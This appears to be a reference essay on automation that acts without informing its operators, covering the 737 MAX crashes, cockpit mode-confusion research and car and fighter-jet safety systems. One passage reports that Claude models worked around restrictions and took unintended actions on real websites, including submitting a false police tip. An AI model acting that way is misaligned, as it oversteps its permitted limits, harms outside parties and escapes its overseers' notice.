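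Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 lifted off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack vane reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15, according to the Ethiopian accident investigation bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). The captain's column began to shake. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain pulled back with more than 90 pounds of force before trimming the nose up. MCAS activated again five seconds after the captain stopped trimming.

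The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the bulletin instructed, so a third MCAS activation did not move the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was already far out of position, and at the aircraft's high speed the force of the air prevented the crew from moving it back by hand. Dekker and Woods point out that the crew could then trim only by restoring electric power, which also reactivated MCAS. The pilots briefly trimmed up, and about five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth and last time and moved the stabiliser down. All 157 people on board died.

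Investigators disagreed about how much these pilots could have been expected to do. The NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, objected that EAIB was misleading in citing a lack of MCAS documentation, since Boeing had informed every MAX operator four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* also quotes the NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time, and notes that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots written instructions but not formal training.

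The second crash shows that telling pilots about a strong function may not be enough to make it safe. It does not show that silence was harmless, because nothing in the cockpit indicated that MCAS was acting or that it was using a false reading. Boeing's messages had given airlines general knowledge of MCAS and of what to do if the nose dropped, but the pilots still had to work out what was happening while the column shook and the instruments disagreed. They also lacked directability, because the switch that stopped MCAS disabled the only trim control strong enough to undo its effect.

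### Which faults were strength and which were silence

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. KNKT lists the changes Boeing was preparing a year earlier, and *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) presents the revised software logic. Each change corrects a different fault, which helps to separate the faults. The last column of the table is this reference's inference from the flight data.

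| Change | Fault corrected | Probable effect on the accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS stays off if the two vanes differ by 5.5 degrees or more | Neither strength nor silence: bad input | MCAS would not have acted on either flight |
| MCAS acts only once for each high-angle event | Strength | One push to correct, not a series |
| Pilots can always overcome MCAS by pulling the column | Strength, and poor directability | The column alone would have been enough |
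| The disagreement alert works on every aircraft | Silence about failure | Lion Air's maintenance staff would probably have found the bad vane; the Ethiopian crew would have had a warning only after take-off |
| Manuals and training cover MCAS | Silence about operation | Lion Air's pilots might have recognised the problem sooner |

The table omits some contributing faults because they had little to do with MCAS's design; they would count as failures even on an aircraft with no automation. The repair shop miscalibrated a vane, the test after its installation missed the error, the first Lion Air captain left important symptoms out of the log, and the second crew coordinated poorly.

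Only comparing the vanes would have prevented both crashes without help from the pilots. The two limits on the system's strength would probably have made the situation manageable even if the crew never understood it. The changes that addressed its silence would have improved the odds only if someone had used the information in time. On these two flights, the system's strength made the bad reading dangerous, and its silence made recovery less likely. Boeing introduced the changes together, so it is impossible to tell from the aircraft's later safety record how much each contributed.

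Earlier flights suggest that pilots could usually cope with misleading stall warnings when no automated function was also pushing the nose down. Boeing had records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a 737's stall warning activated during or shortly after take-off. Crews turned back on 18 of them, diverted on three and continued to their destination on five, and the outcome of one is unknown. Most of the warnings were false, caused by vane failures, and nearly all the aircraft were older models without MCAS. Those pilots, too, had a shaking column and sometimes conflicting instruments. The comparison is rough, since the crews and faults differed and Boeing only knew of events that someone reported.

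Boeing's redesign made failures of MCAS much more visible to pilots but left its normal operation largely hidden. The changes that KNKT lists include an alert when the vanes disagree, but no signal that MCAS is working normally.

### Automation that masks a fault

MCAS created an emergency by acting on a false reading. Automation can also delay the discovery of a real fault by compensating for it. Skraaning and Jamieson cite Air Transat flight 236 as a case in which an automatic system hid a component's failure.

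In August 2001, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon when a fuel line on its right engine began to leak. The automatic fuel system moved fuel forward from a tank in the tail, which slowed the fall in the leaking wing's fuel level. The pilots first saw odd engine oil readings, which did not suggest a fuel leak. When a message about a fuel imbalance between the wings finally appeared, they opened a valve that sent fuel from the good side to the leaking one. Both engines ran out of fuel, and the crew glided to a landing in the Azores. All 306 people on board survived.

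The fuel system worked as its designers intended and took no control away from the pilots. If the design had a flaw, it was that the system made the leak less visible without warning the pilots that fuel was disappearing faster than the engines could burn it. But the pilots also misread the evidence they had, and made the loss worse by opening the valve. A clearer display of total fuel loss might have helped, but we can't tell from this accident by how much.

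In the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, automation masked the effects of a faulty sensor. As the Boeing 737 approached Amsterdam in February 2009, its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, wrongly indicated that the aircraft was at ground level. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, therefore reduced power as if for touchdown. As van Paassen and colleagues describe, the autopilot was still flying the approach and kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path. The aircraft slowed until it stalled and crashed, killing nine people.

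The autopilot held the aircraft on the path, which hid the most obvious sign of too little power: sinking below the path. The crew had also started the final descent too high, so they expected low power for a while. A display showed that the autothrottle had switched to its landing mode, but nobody on the flight deck recognised in time what that meant. The pilots had no indication that it had switched because it was using a false height. Missed mode changes like this one are a main concern of the cockpit studies of the 1980s and 1990s.

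### Was the MAX only a case of bad sensor design?

The MAX seems to be a clear case for using a second sensor instead of informing the pilots. The two angle-of-attack vanes differed by 21 degrees on one accident flight and by up to 59 on the other, far more than the 5.5 degrees at which the revised MCAS switches off. If Boeing had connected both vanes from the start, MCAS could have stayed strong and silent and neither aircraft would have crashed. On this view, the accidents show that engineers should not trust a single sensor, which they already knew, and provide little evidence on whether operators should be informed.

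The Turkish accident supports Dekker and Woods's reply that such fixes deal with one accident at a time. Nine years before the MAX crashes, a faulty sensor on another 737 led an automatic system to respond correctly to a situation that did not exist. The sensor, the function and the manoeuvre were all different, so connecting a second vane to MCAS would not have helped that flight. Dekker and Woods also object when analysts, with time and knowledge the crew lacked, find a way the crew could have escaped an accident and conclude that the design needs no wider change.

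KNKT's findings suggest that the sensor fault and the lack of information given to pilots were connected. Boeing accepted one vane because it assumed that pilots would handle a false activation quickly and correctly, which in effect made them the backup for the sensor. Yet Boeing gave them no description of MCAS, no training in how it could fail and, on most aircraft, no alert that the vanes disagreed. A designer has to either give operators what they need to cover for a weak component or make the component reliable enough not to need their help.

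The sensor fix also requires some disclosure. Comparing two vanes can show that one is wrong, but not which one, so the revised MCAS switches itself off when their readings disagree. The pilots then lose a function that the aircraft needed for certification, and a display alert shows the disagreement.

It is harder to say whether showing pilots the vane reading would have saved either flight. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine an observer who could see what MCAS was receiving. Because the aircraft was climbing and accelerating normally while the vane indicated a stall, the observer would conclude that the vane had failed. The reasoning is sound, but the observer has only one signal to think about. The real pilots were also dealing with alarms, checklists and conflicting instruments, and they might have missed another reading.

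### What pilots have a right to know

US certification rules now address both observability and directability. Under 14 CFR 25.1302, which dates from 2013, any behaviour of cockpit equipment that matters to operating the aircraft must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The rule does not require equipment to announce everything it does, so its effect depends heavily on which behaviour a manufacturer considers relevant to the crew. Boeing, for example, had argued that pilots would not normally encounter MCAS.

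The rule came one amendment too late to be part of the standard that KNKT gives for the MAX's major changes. To explain why MCAS was missing from the manual, KNKT cites another rule, 14 CFR 25.1585(b), which excludes information that is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control. That rule is meant to keep manuals usable. But a function that acts without the crew is, almost by definition, outside their control until it goes wrong, so a manufacturer could use the rule to justify omitting the kind of function that may later surprise the crew.

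The question arose again later with a load reduction device in the MAX's engines, which limits damaging vibration if the fan becomes badly unbalanced, for example after a bird strike. It works without any action by the pilots. In 2023, it activated after bird strikes on two Southwest Airlines flights, one leaving Havana and the other New Orleans. Oil escaped into the hot engine, and smoke entered the cabin on the first flight and the cockpit on the second. Both aircraft landed safely.

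In urgent recommendations issued in June 2025, the NTSB called for a design change to stop the smoke. It also wanted airlines to tell pilots of these aircraft that the device could fill the cockpit with smoke during take-off or landing, which it considered critical for them to know. The device is a mechanical safeguard that, unlike MCAS, makes no decisions, and it worked as intended on both flights. Pilots cannot control it, but they need to know about its side effect so that they can recognise where the smoke is coming from and shut off the air supply from that engine. Even a function that can reasonably work unseen may therefore have consequences that operators need to know about in advance.

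### Which events reach the record

Accident reports are good evidence of how a failure can happen. Flight recorders captured each movement of the MAX's stabiliser and the force on the controls, which leaves little doubt that MCAS repeatedly overrode the pilots. This is enough to establish the existence claim, that silent automation has sometimes contributed to harm. It supports the tendency claim much more weakly because, as with Norman's cases, flights on which silent automation worked rarely produce a report.

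The reports also cannot establish how much silence contributed to an accident. KNKT names nine contributing factors for Lion Air and states that their order does not show how much each contributed. For the Ethiopian crash, summaries of the same investigation differ in emphasis. *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) reports that EAIB named "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause. BEA, the French investigation agency, lists a damaged sensor, inappropriate actions by the crew and the activation of MCAS on its page *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. The agencies also disagreed about the sensor. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane, and complained that EAIB's final report omitted the evidence for this.

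KNKT believes that pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance. This is plausible, but hindsight makes it harder to judge, because its investigators already knew which of the many warnings mattered. The two Lion Air flights come closer to a test, because they involved the same aircraft and the same faulty vane. One crew survived without being told about MCAS. But neither crew knew about it, so comparing the flights cannot show what difference telling them would have made. The crews also differed in their briefing and teamwork, and only one had a third pilot.

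The record also leaves out failures that nobody notices. A serious failure in aviation usually leaves wreckage or a frightened crew, but software that acts on other people's websites may leave neither. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and work inside the company. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

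In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the action, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*.

The model was strong in that it could act on a real website without a person approving each step, and in practice silent in that nobody responsible for it stepped in when it did. Anthropic later established what had happened, so some record of the action must have existed. As with the small mode displays in the cockpits Woods and Sarter studied, having the data was not enough to make anyone notice. The two months include both detection and reporting, so we can't tell from them how long the action went unnoticed. Other actions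 of this kind may have gone undetected, and no count of published incidents would include them.

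## Surveys of pilots and early cockpit simulator studies

Accident reports cover few of the flights on which automation confuses a crew. To learn about the rest, researchers surveyed airline pilots and then watched pilots fly simulators. They focused on the flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner along a stored route and control its climb, descent and speed.

Pilots can type a whole route into this system on a keyboard unit, or dial in a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, on a panel below the windscreen. They select a mode, which determines what the system does with the targets. For example, one mode holds a chosen rate of climb, while another holds a chosen speed and lets the rate of climb vary. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active.

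Mode awareness is a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, contrast it with the older idea of mode error, which came from work on simple devices such as word processors. A word processor does nothing until its user acts, so the typical mistake is giving a command that means something else in the current mode. A flight management system can fly for hours and change modes along the way, so its pilots can also err by failing to intervene.

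An automation surprise often results from an earlier loss of mode awareness. A mistyped entry or missed mode change may not visibly affect the aircraft for many minutes.

### What pilots reported

In 1986 and 1987, Wiener asked volunteer Boeing 757 pilots to rate statements about their aircraft. According to figures Sarter and Woods reproduce, about 55% of those with more than a year on the 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

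Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline whether they agreed with the same two statements. They also asked the pilots to describe incidents, because ratings cannot show what the surprises were. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed. A "glass cockpit" has computer-driven displays in place of most dials.

| 737-300 pilots | Automation still surprises me | There are modes I don't understand |
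|---|---|---|
| All who replied | 67% | 45% |
| Under 1,200 hours of line experience | 79% | 51% |
| No earlier glass-cockpit aircraft | 72% | 54% |
| Earlier glass-cockpit aircraft | 42% | 11% |

Sarter and Woods thought these ratings basically replicated Wiener's. That is fair for the first statement, but their figure for the second is more than twice his. Experience may explain part of the gap, since it made a large difference within the 737 group.

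Just over 60 of the incidents concerned vertical navigation, the modes that calculate and fly a profile for climb and descent. In 25 of these, pilots said they could not picture the path the system had calculated. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet on instructions from air traffic control but left the original altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the calculated path.

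Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. But 54 were about keyboard entries that the system rejected, mostly because the airline was running three versions of the software that required different formats. The system flagged these entries as invalid but gave no instructions for correcting them. Much of these pilots' annoyance therefore came from clumsy automation rather than silent automation.

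Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so. If none of the others had ever been surprised, the true share would be about 10%, not 67%. The survey is therefore better evidence of which problems occur than of how often they occur. Sarter and Woods also observed 15 simulator sessions with ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. They saw the same kinds of difficulty late in the training, and these observations did not depend on who chose to return a survey.

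### How a mode changes without a command

The indirect mode change that 737 pilots reported most often starts when a pilot selects a rate of climb or descent. If the rate is too high for the aircraft to keep its speed within limits, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed. The rate can then change dramatically although nobody has touched a control.

An Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after a change that was harder to foresee. Sarter and Woods reconstruct it as follows:

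1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had selected earlier, and the system began to capture that altitude.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Normally a pilot also has to pull the altitude knob to start an "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and the system controls speed by raising or lowering the nose.
3. During altitude capture, however, selecting a lower altitude was enough to start an open descent.
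4. With the engines at idle, the system could keep the selected speed only by descending steeply. In this mode it also ignored any altitude limits stored in the computer.
5. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

The pilot did give an input, but Sarter and Woods infer from the sequence of events that the pilot had probably not noticed a condition on which its effect depended. They suggest that the pilot did not expect a mode change and so had little reason to check the mode display. The open descent mode had its own indication in the cockpit, unlike the function behind the 737 MAX crashes.

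A mode can also fail to change when the crew expects it to. In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, NASA's Barshi (2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which was shot down in 1983. Barshi thinks it likely that the pilots did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode. A display that drew attention only to changes would not have alerted them. Barshi therefore wants automation to indicate both when a change is coming and when the conditions for an expected change are missing.

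### What twenty pilots failed to predict or notice

Problems that arise in rare situations seldom appear in a survey. In an experiment published in 1994, Sarter and Woods therefore built such situations into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time in a 737-300 trainer, while an instructor acted as the other pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it.

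Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The group did much worse when the experimenters asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle controls the thrust levers, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. Of the four who included it, one did not know why it was necessary.

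The pilots only described what they would do. Some said later that they would have held the levers back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to advance would think of this. Because the pilots answered before the take-off began, the result shows a gap in their knowledge but little about the display. Sarter and Woods argue that the display contributes to the gap, because pilots who get weak feedback in service cannot easily discover what they have misunderstood. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

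Other questions produced similar results. Five pilots could name both main autothrottle indications that appear during take-off, and three could name neither. Seven did not know any way to disengage the approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, though a pilot might have to do so quickly to avoid another aircraft.

In a more direct test of the display, the experimenters cut the glideslope, the radio signal that marks the correct descent path, at about 3,000 feet on the final approach. The glideslope indication and the steering bars disappeared from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that making something disappear may be a poor way to signal a fault.

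Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to engage a mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. Part of the experienced pilots' skill was choosing simpler automation when they were busy. To intercept a radio course soon after take-off, thirteen of them used a basic mode from the panel, while five of the trainees programmed the computer. At 29,000 feet, where there was more time, eleven of the experienced pilots chose to program a descent.

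Even so, the experienced pilots had more gaps in their knowledge than the earlier survey suggested. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If that is common, surveys will underestimate the problem, because pilots cannot report a misunderstanding they have not discovered.

A sample of twenty can show that a weakness exists among qualified pilots, but gives only a rough idea of how common it is. These pilots were volunteers, but even if they had been a random sample, the 80% who left out the autothrottle step would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 58% to 92%. They also flew without a normal crew, a common limitation in this field. According to *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017), researchers have mostly studied individual pilots at the controls, and seldom how two pilots monitor together.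 A second pilot might catch a mode change that the first missed, or might be just as confused by it.

The most important limitation is that every pilot had the same displays, so the experiment cannot show how many of the errors pilots would have avoided with better feedback.

Sarter and Woods then studied the Airbus A320, whose automation had more autonomy and authority. They collected accounts of surprises from its pilots in a survey published in 1997, then ran a full-mission simulation. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports that mode errors and surprises still occurred in the simulation, and that there were more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the A320's systems were more autonomous and more closely linked. The result fits the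 idea that stronger automation makes errors of inaction more likely, but it is weak evidence that autonomy is the cause, since the A320 differs from the 737-300 in many other ways.

### Displayed, but not noticed or understood

If pilots miss a mode change, the display may have omitted it, they may not have looked, or they may have looked without understanding what it meant. Researchers often cannot tell which happened from interviews and simulator performance alone. Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois therefore ran a study that recorded where pilots looked.

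*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study in which ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the second pilot. The flight included route changes, new altitude restrictions and the loss of the glideslope. At three points the experimenters also artificially changed a mode shown on the display to see whether the pilot would notice. They recorded eye movements throughout and tested each pilot's understanding of the automation afterwards.

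Sarter, Randall Mumaw, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published the results in 2007. The pilots monitored basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the system changed modes by itself. In other cases they looked at the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

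This finding complicates the case against silent automation, because the mode information was on the display. The cockpit could still count as silent by Woods and Sarter's test of observability, but calling it silent because pilots missed something would be circular. Eye tracking helps avoid this circularity by showing where pilots looked, whether or not they understood what they saw.

The remedy depends on whether pilots look at an indication. If they never look at it, it may need to be more conspicuous, or they may need to learn when to check it. If they look but do not understand it, they need a clearer display or better knowledge of the modes. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that emphasise changes, show what should happen next and let a pilot spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. Their model was the moving map, which shows the aircraft's route ahead, and they wanted something similar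 for climbs and descents.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman cite the 2007 study as evidence that looking at an indication may not ensure awareness of it. They add that people can be aware of information they have not looked at directly. For instance, a pilot might notice movement at the edge of vision or hear a change in the engines. They recommend combining eye tracking with other measures, such as pilots' reports and control inputs.

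### Cues at the edge of vision

In a simulator experiment published in 2001, Mark Nikolic and Sarter compared existing mode indications, which pilots have to look at directly, with two designs that pilots could detect with peripheral vision. Pilots detected more of the uncommanded mode changes and responded faster with both new designs. The new cues interfered with the pilots' other visual tasks no more than the existing indications did.

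This experiment varied the feedback, so it is better evidence about display design than the surveys or the 1994 simulator study. Its results are consistent with those of the wrist-vibration study that Lee and Seppelt report. Both suggest that a cockpit can give pilots more feedback about the automation without adding text to the main display.

These studies, however, mainly measured whether pilots noticed a change, which is only part of mode awareness. A peripheral cue might have made the pilot at Bangalore look at the mode display, but the pilot would still have had to know what an open descent does and understand why it was dangerous at that height while there was time to add power.

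A cue that is hard to miss can also interrupt more urgent work. The FAA's 2003 design standard recommends that automation keep users informed of its mode and intent, and warns that poor feedback makes automation "silent". It also recommends that automation not interrupt people when their workload is high. These recommendations can conflict in an airliner because modes change most often during busy climbs and descents. The peripheral cues are promising because they seem to reduce this conflict.

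### Whether mode confusion persists

Much of this research is more than 20 years old, and aircraft and training have changed since. But cockpit designs stay in use for a long time. In 2000, Mumaw expected new interfaces to take longer to introduce than better training, and Boeing was working with US airlines on training to explain why and when to use each mode.

Later evidence suggests that surprises are still common but usually harmless. *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots published in 2017, found that pilots experienced about three a year on average, or one every 100 flights for someone who makes 300 flights a year. Fewer than 10% of the surprises that the researchers reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. The sample was representative of Dutch airline pilots, so the survey's estimate of frequency is more useful than the 1992 survey's. The estimate still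 depends on memory, and pilots could report only the surprises they had noticed.

Barshi, who is qualified to fly both the A320 and the 737, wrote in 2024 that people still struggle to supervise automation and to take over from it in time. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement of how often it happens. Barshi wants designers to make systems less silent, but does not expect the problem to disappear soon. In the meantime, Barshi advises operators to learn the logic of their systems and keep up a "proper paranoia", ready for even very reliable automation to do something unexpected.

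## Safety records of automation that works unseen

Cockpit studies concentrate on automation that surprises its operators, so they provide little evidence about automation that rarely does. Some functions in cars and fighter jets take control for a few seconds without the operator's approval, then hand it back. If silent automation always did harm, the safety records of these functions should show it.

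### Electronic stability control

A car skids when its tyres cannot grip well enough to hold its path. Either the rear slides outwards and the car starts to spin, or the front slides and the car runs wide of the bend. A skilled driver can often stop a spin by briefly steering the other way, but an average driver in a panic is unlikely to do so. Electronic stability control uses the brakes to make the correction. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made the system compulsory on new cars with its 2007 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, which explains how it works.

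Sensors measure the car's speed v, its sideways acceleration a, and its yaw rate (how fast it rotates about a vertical axis). A car that follows a curve of radius R without sliding has a sideways acceleration of v²/R and rotates at v/R, so its yaw rate should equal a/v. Suppose a car takes a left-hand bend at 20 metres per second with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. Its yaw rate should be 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. If the sensor measures 17 degrees per second, the rear is sliding out, and the computer briefly brakes the right front wheel to turn the car back. The computer also compares the car's rotation with the angle of the steering wheel, and if the car is turning less than the driver is steering, it brakes the left rear wheel. In both cases it also cuts engine power.

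The correction can begin before the driver senses a skid, and it happens so quickly that the driver sees no need to adjust the steering. Honda told the regulator that drivers do feel the brakes and throttle working, but they do not have to interpret the feeling. They only need to keep steering where they want to go, as most people do anyway.

NHTSA estimated from crash data that stability control prevents 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles. For rollovers in such crashes, the estimates were 71% and 84%. The agency expected the system to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. NHTSA later estimated that it saved more than 7,000 lives from 2011 through 2015. That is far fewer per year, partly because the requirement covered only new vehicles and many older ones still lacked the system.

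NHTSA typically compares similar vehicles with and without stability control, as it did in a study of rollovers that used crash data from 2013 to 2015. These comparisons measure the system's net effect, so if it brakes the wrong wheel and causes a crash, that crash counts against it.

The US standard lets stability control operate without notifying the driver, but a yellow lamp must light when the system has a fault and stay lit for as long as the fault lasts and the ignition is on. To test the lamp, technicians disconnect a component and drive the car at about 30 miles per hour for at least two minutes, turning both left and right. The car has to move because the computer can detect some faults only by comparing readings from several sensors. The test does not cover a connected sensor that sends a plausible but false reading, as happened with MCAS.

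Losing stability control is also tolerable for the driver. NHTSA reasons that a driver waiting for a repair is at no more risk than someone in an older car that never had the system. This is true if the system simply stops working, but not if it brakes a wheel by mistake.

### Whether drivers gain from knowing that it acted

Stability control is less silent than its reputation suggests. In the 28 equipped vehicles NHTSA examined, every manufacturer appeared to show drivers when the system was acting, usually with a flashing symbol. The crash record therefore comes largely from cars that signaled each correction, though few drivers may have looked at the dashboard during a skid. This makes stability control a weaker counterexample than it first seems to the claim that hiding what automation does inherently harms the people who oversee it.

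In a better test, the agency's researchers had people drive a simulated car with stability control on a wet road, and varied only the signal they got when the system corrected the car. Drivers who saw a flashing lamp typically glanced at the instrument panel twice, while those with a steady lamp or no signal glanced once. The extra glance made no significant difference to how often they lost control, left the road or crashed. Drivers who heard a sound looked at the panel for about twice as long as those with no signal and left the road about twice as often, a difference that was statistically significant for older drivers.

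Toyota, whose cars used both a sound and a flashing lamp, suggested that drivers who got only the sound had been looking for a lamp to explain it. The objection is reasonable because nobody had tested the two together, but Toyota offered no data to show that adding a lamp would solve the problem. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained that part of the study used only 20 drivers. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect of the flashing lamp.

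Consumers Union, which tests cars for buyers, argued for signals on different grounds. Its engineers had found that signals gave early notice of slippery roads, so a driver could slow down before an emergency. NHTSA agreed that this made sense for a driver travelling roughly straight ahead, but not for one already trying to avoid a crash. A signal that distracts a driver during a skid might still be useful a few seconds later, and the agency had begun testing a lamp that lit only after the correction. In the end, NHTSA neither required nor banned signals.

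### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes were in wide use before stability control, and their early record was disappointing. When a wheel is about to lock, the system releases and reapplies the brake many times a second, so the tyre keeps rolling and the driver can still steer. The driver feels the pedal pulsate and may hear a grinding noise. Some drivers new to the system took this for a fault and eased off. Others pumped the pedal, as they had learned to do in older cars. Both reactions reduce braking, because the system works properly only if the driver presses hard and holds the pedal down.

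The pulsating pedal of anti-lock brakes gave drivers feedback that was hard to miss, but it did not help those who didn't know what it meant. Stability control avoids this problem because drivers can ignore anything they feel and still do the right thing.

As anti-lock brakes replaced conventional ones, fatal crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road appeared to increase. The regulator started a research programme to find out why, according to *Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario* (1999). One possible explanation was that drivers misunderstood the brake pedal. Another was that when drivers turned the wheel sharply in a panic, anti-lock brakes let the car follow the steering off the road, whereas a car with locked wheels would have slid straight on.

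In a test-track experiment, NHTSA confronted drivers with a sudden obstacle. Anti-lock brakes significantly reduced crashes on wet pavement. Drivers braked and steered at the same time, and some steered too much, but few left the road on either wet or dry pavement. This counts against the explanation that drivers with anti-lock brakes steer themselves off the road, although a test track cannot reproduce the speeds and fatigue involved in many fatal crashes.

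NHTSA's long-term study of antilock brakes covers crashes from 1995 on, when public campaigns began teaching people how to use them. NHTSA found that the brakes reduced overall crash involvement by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans, but their net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell by about 12%, while fatal run-off-road crashes of cars rose by about 9%.

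Confusion about the pedal does not explain this pattern well. A driver who eases off or pumps the pedal takes longer to stop, which would most obviously cause more collisions with whatever is ahead, but those collisions became less common on wet roads. The increase in run-off-road crashes also appears in data from after the campaigns began, though the campaigns cannot have reached everyone. Misunderstanding probably reduced the system's benefit somewhat, but neither misunderstanding nor silence explains most of the disappointing result.

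### Ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, preoccupied or unconscious from the force of a turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the US Air Force to prevent these crashes, and it entered service in 2014.

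The software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested the system, the autopilot takes over when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear. The pilot does not have to act but can override the manoeuvre.

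Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would get in their way. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, states that Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The system therefore waits until the last moment at which the recovery will still work. An attentive pilot would normally have pulled up by then. Waiting this long leaves the pilot no time to check the system's decision before it acts.

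Squadrons brief their pilots on what Auto GCAS does, and pilots confirm that it is on as part of their checklist. A conscious pilot would almost certainly notice the manoeuvre. Auto GCAS is therefore silent mainly in that it acts without the pilot's approval, and its pilots had the general knowledge of the system that Boeing kept from the first 737 MAX crews.

Sources differ on how many people the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin's figure appears alongside plans for 2019, so the total may well be higher now. Both counts also leave out some disputed cases in the F-22, described in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. The Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three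 saves in that aircraft, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one.

Lockheed Martin accepts the Alaskan case of June 2020, in which the software took over from a disoriented pilot who was upside down and diving at about 600 miles per hour. One case it does not accept happened over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, when a pilot who had not noticed that the nose was down was losing 9,400 feet a minute. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot levelled off at 1,430. The Safety Center believes that without the alert the aircraft would probably have gone below its safe floor or hit the water. If so, the warning saved the aircraft without the automatic manoeuvre. The system can therefore help by warning a pilot who is still able to respond, as well as by taking over when the pilot cannot.

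Counting a save also means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. A count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and does not show whether pilots take more risks because they have it. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that researchers found the software compatible with pilot culture but wanted more study of misuse, disuse and how trust develops. The US Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

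### Partial driving automation

Partial driving automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. It runs for minutes or hours at a time, so the driver spends long periods supervising it.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and half in simulators. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone, when the automation was on than when they drove themselves. Their mental workload did not change significantly. The analysis excluded studies that looked only at takeovers, so it does not show how often inattentive drivers react too late.

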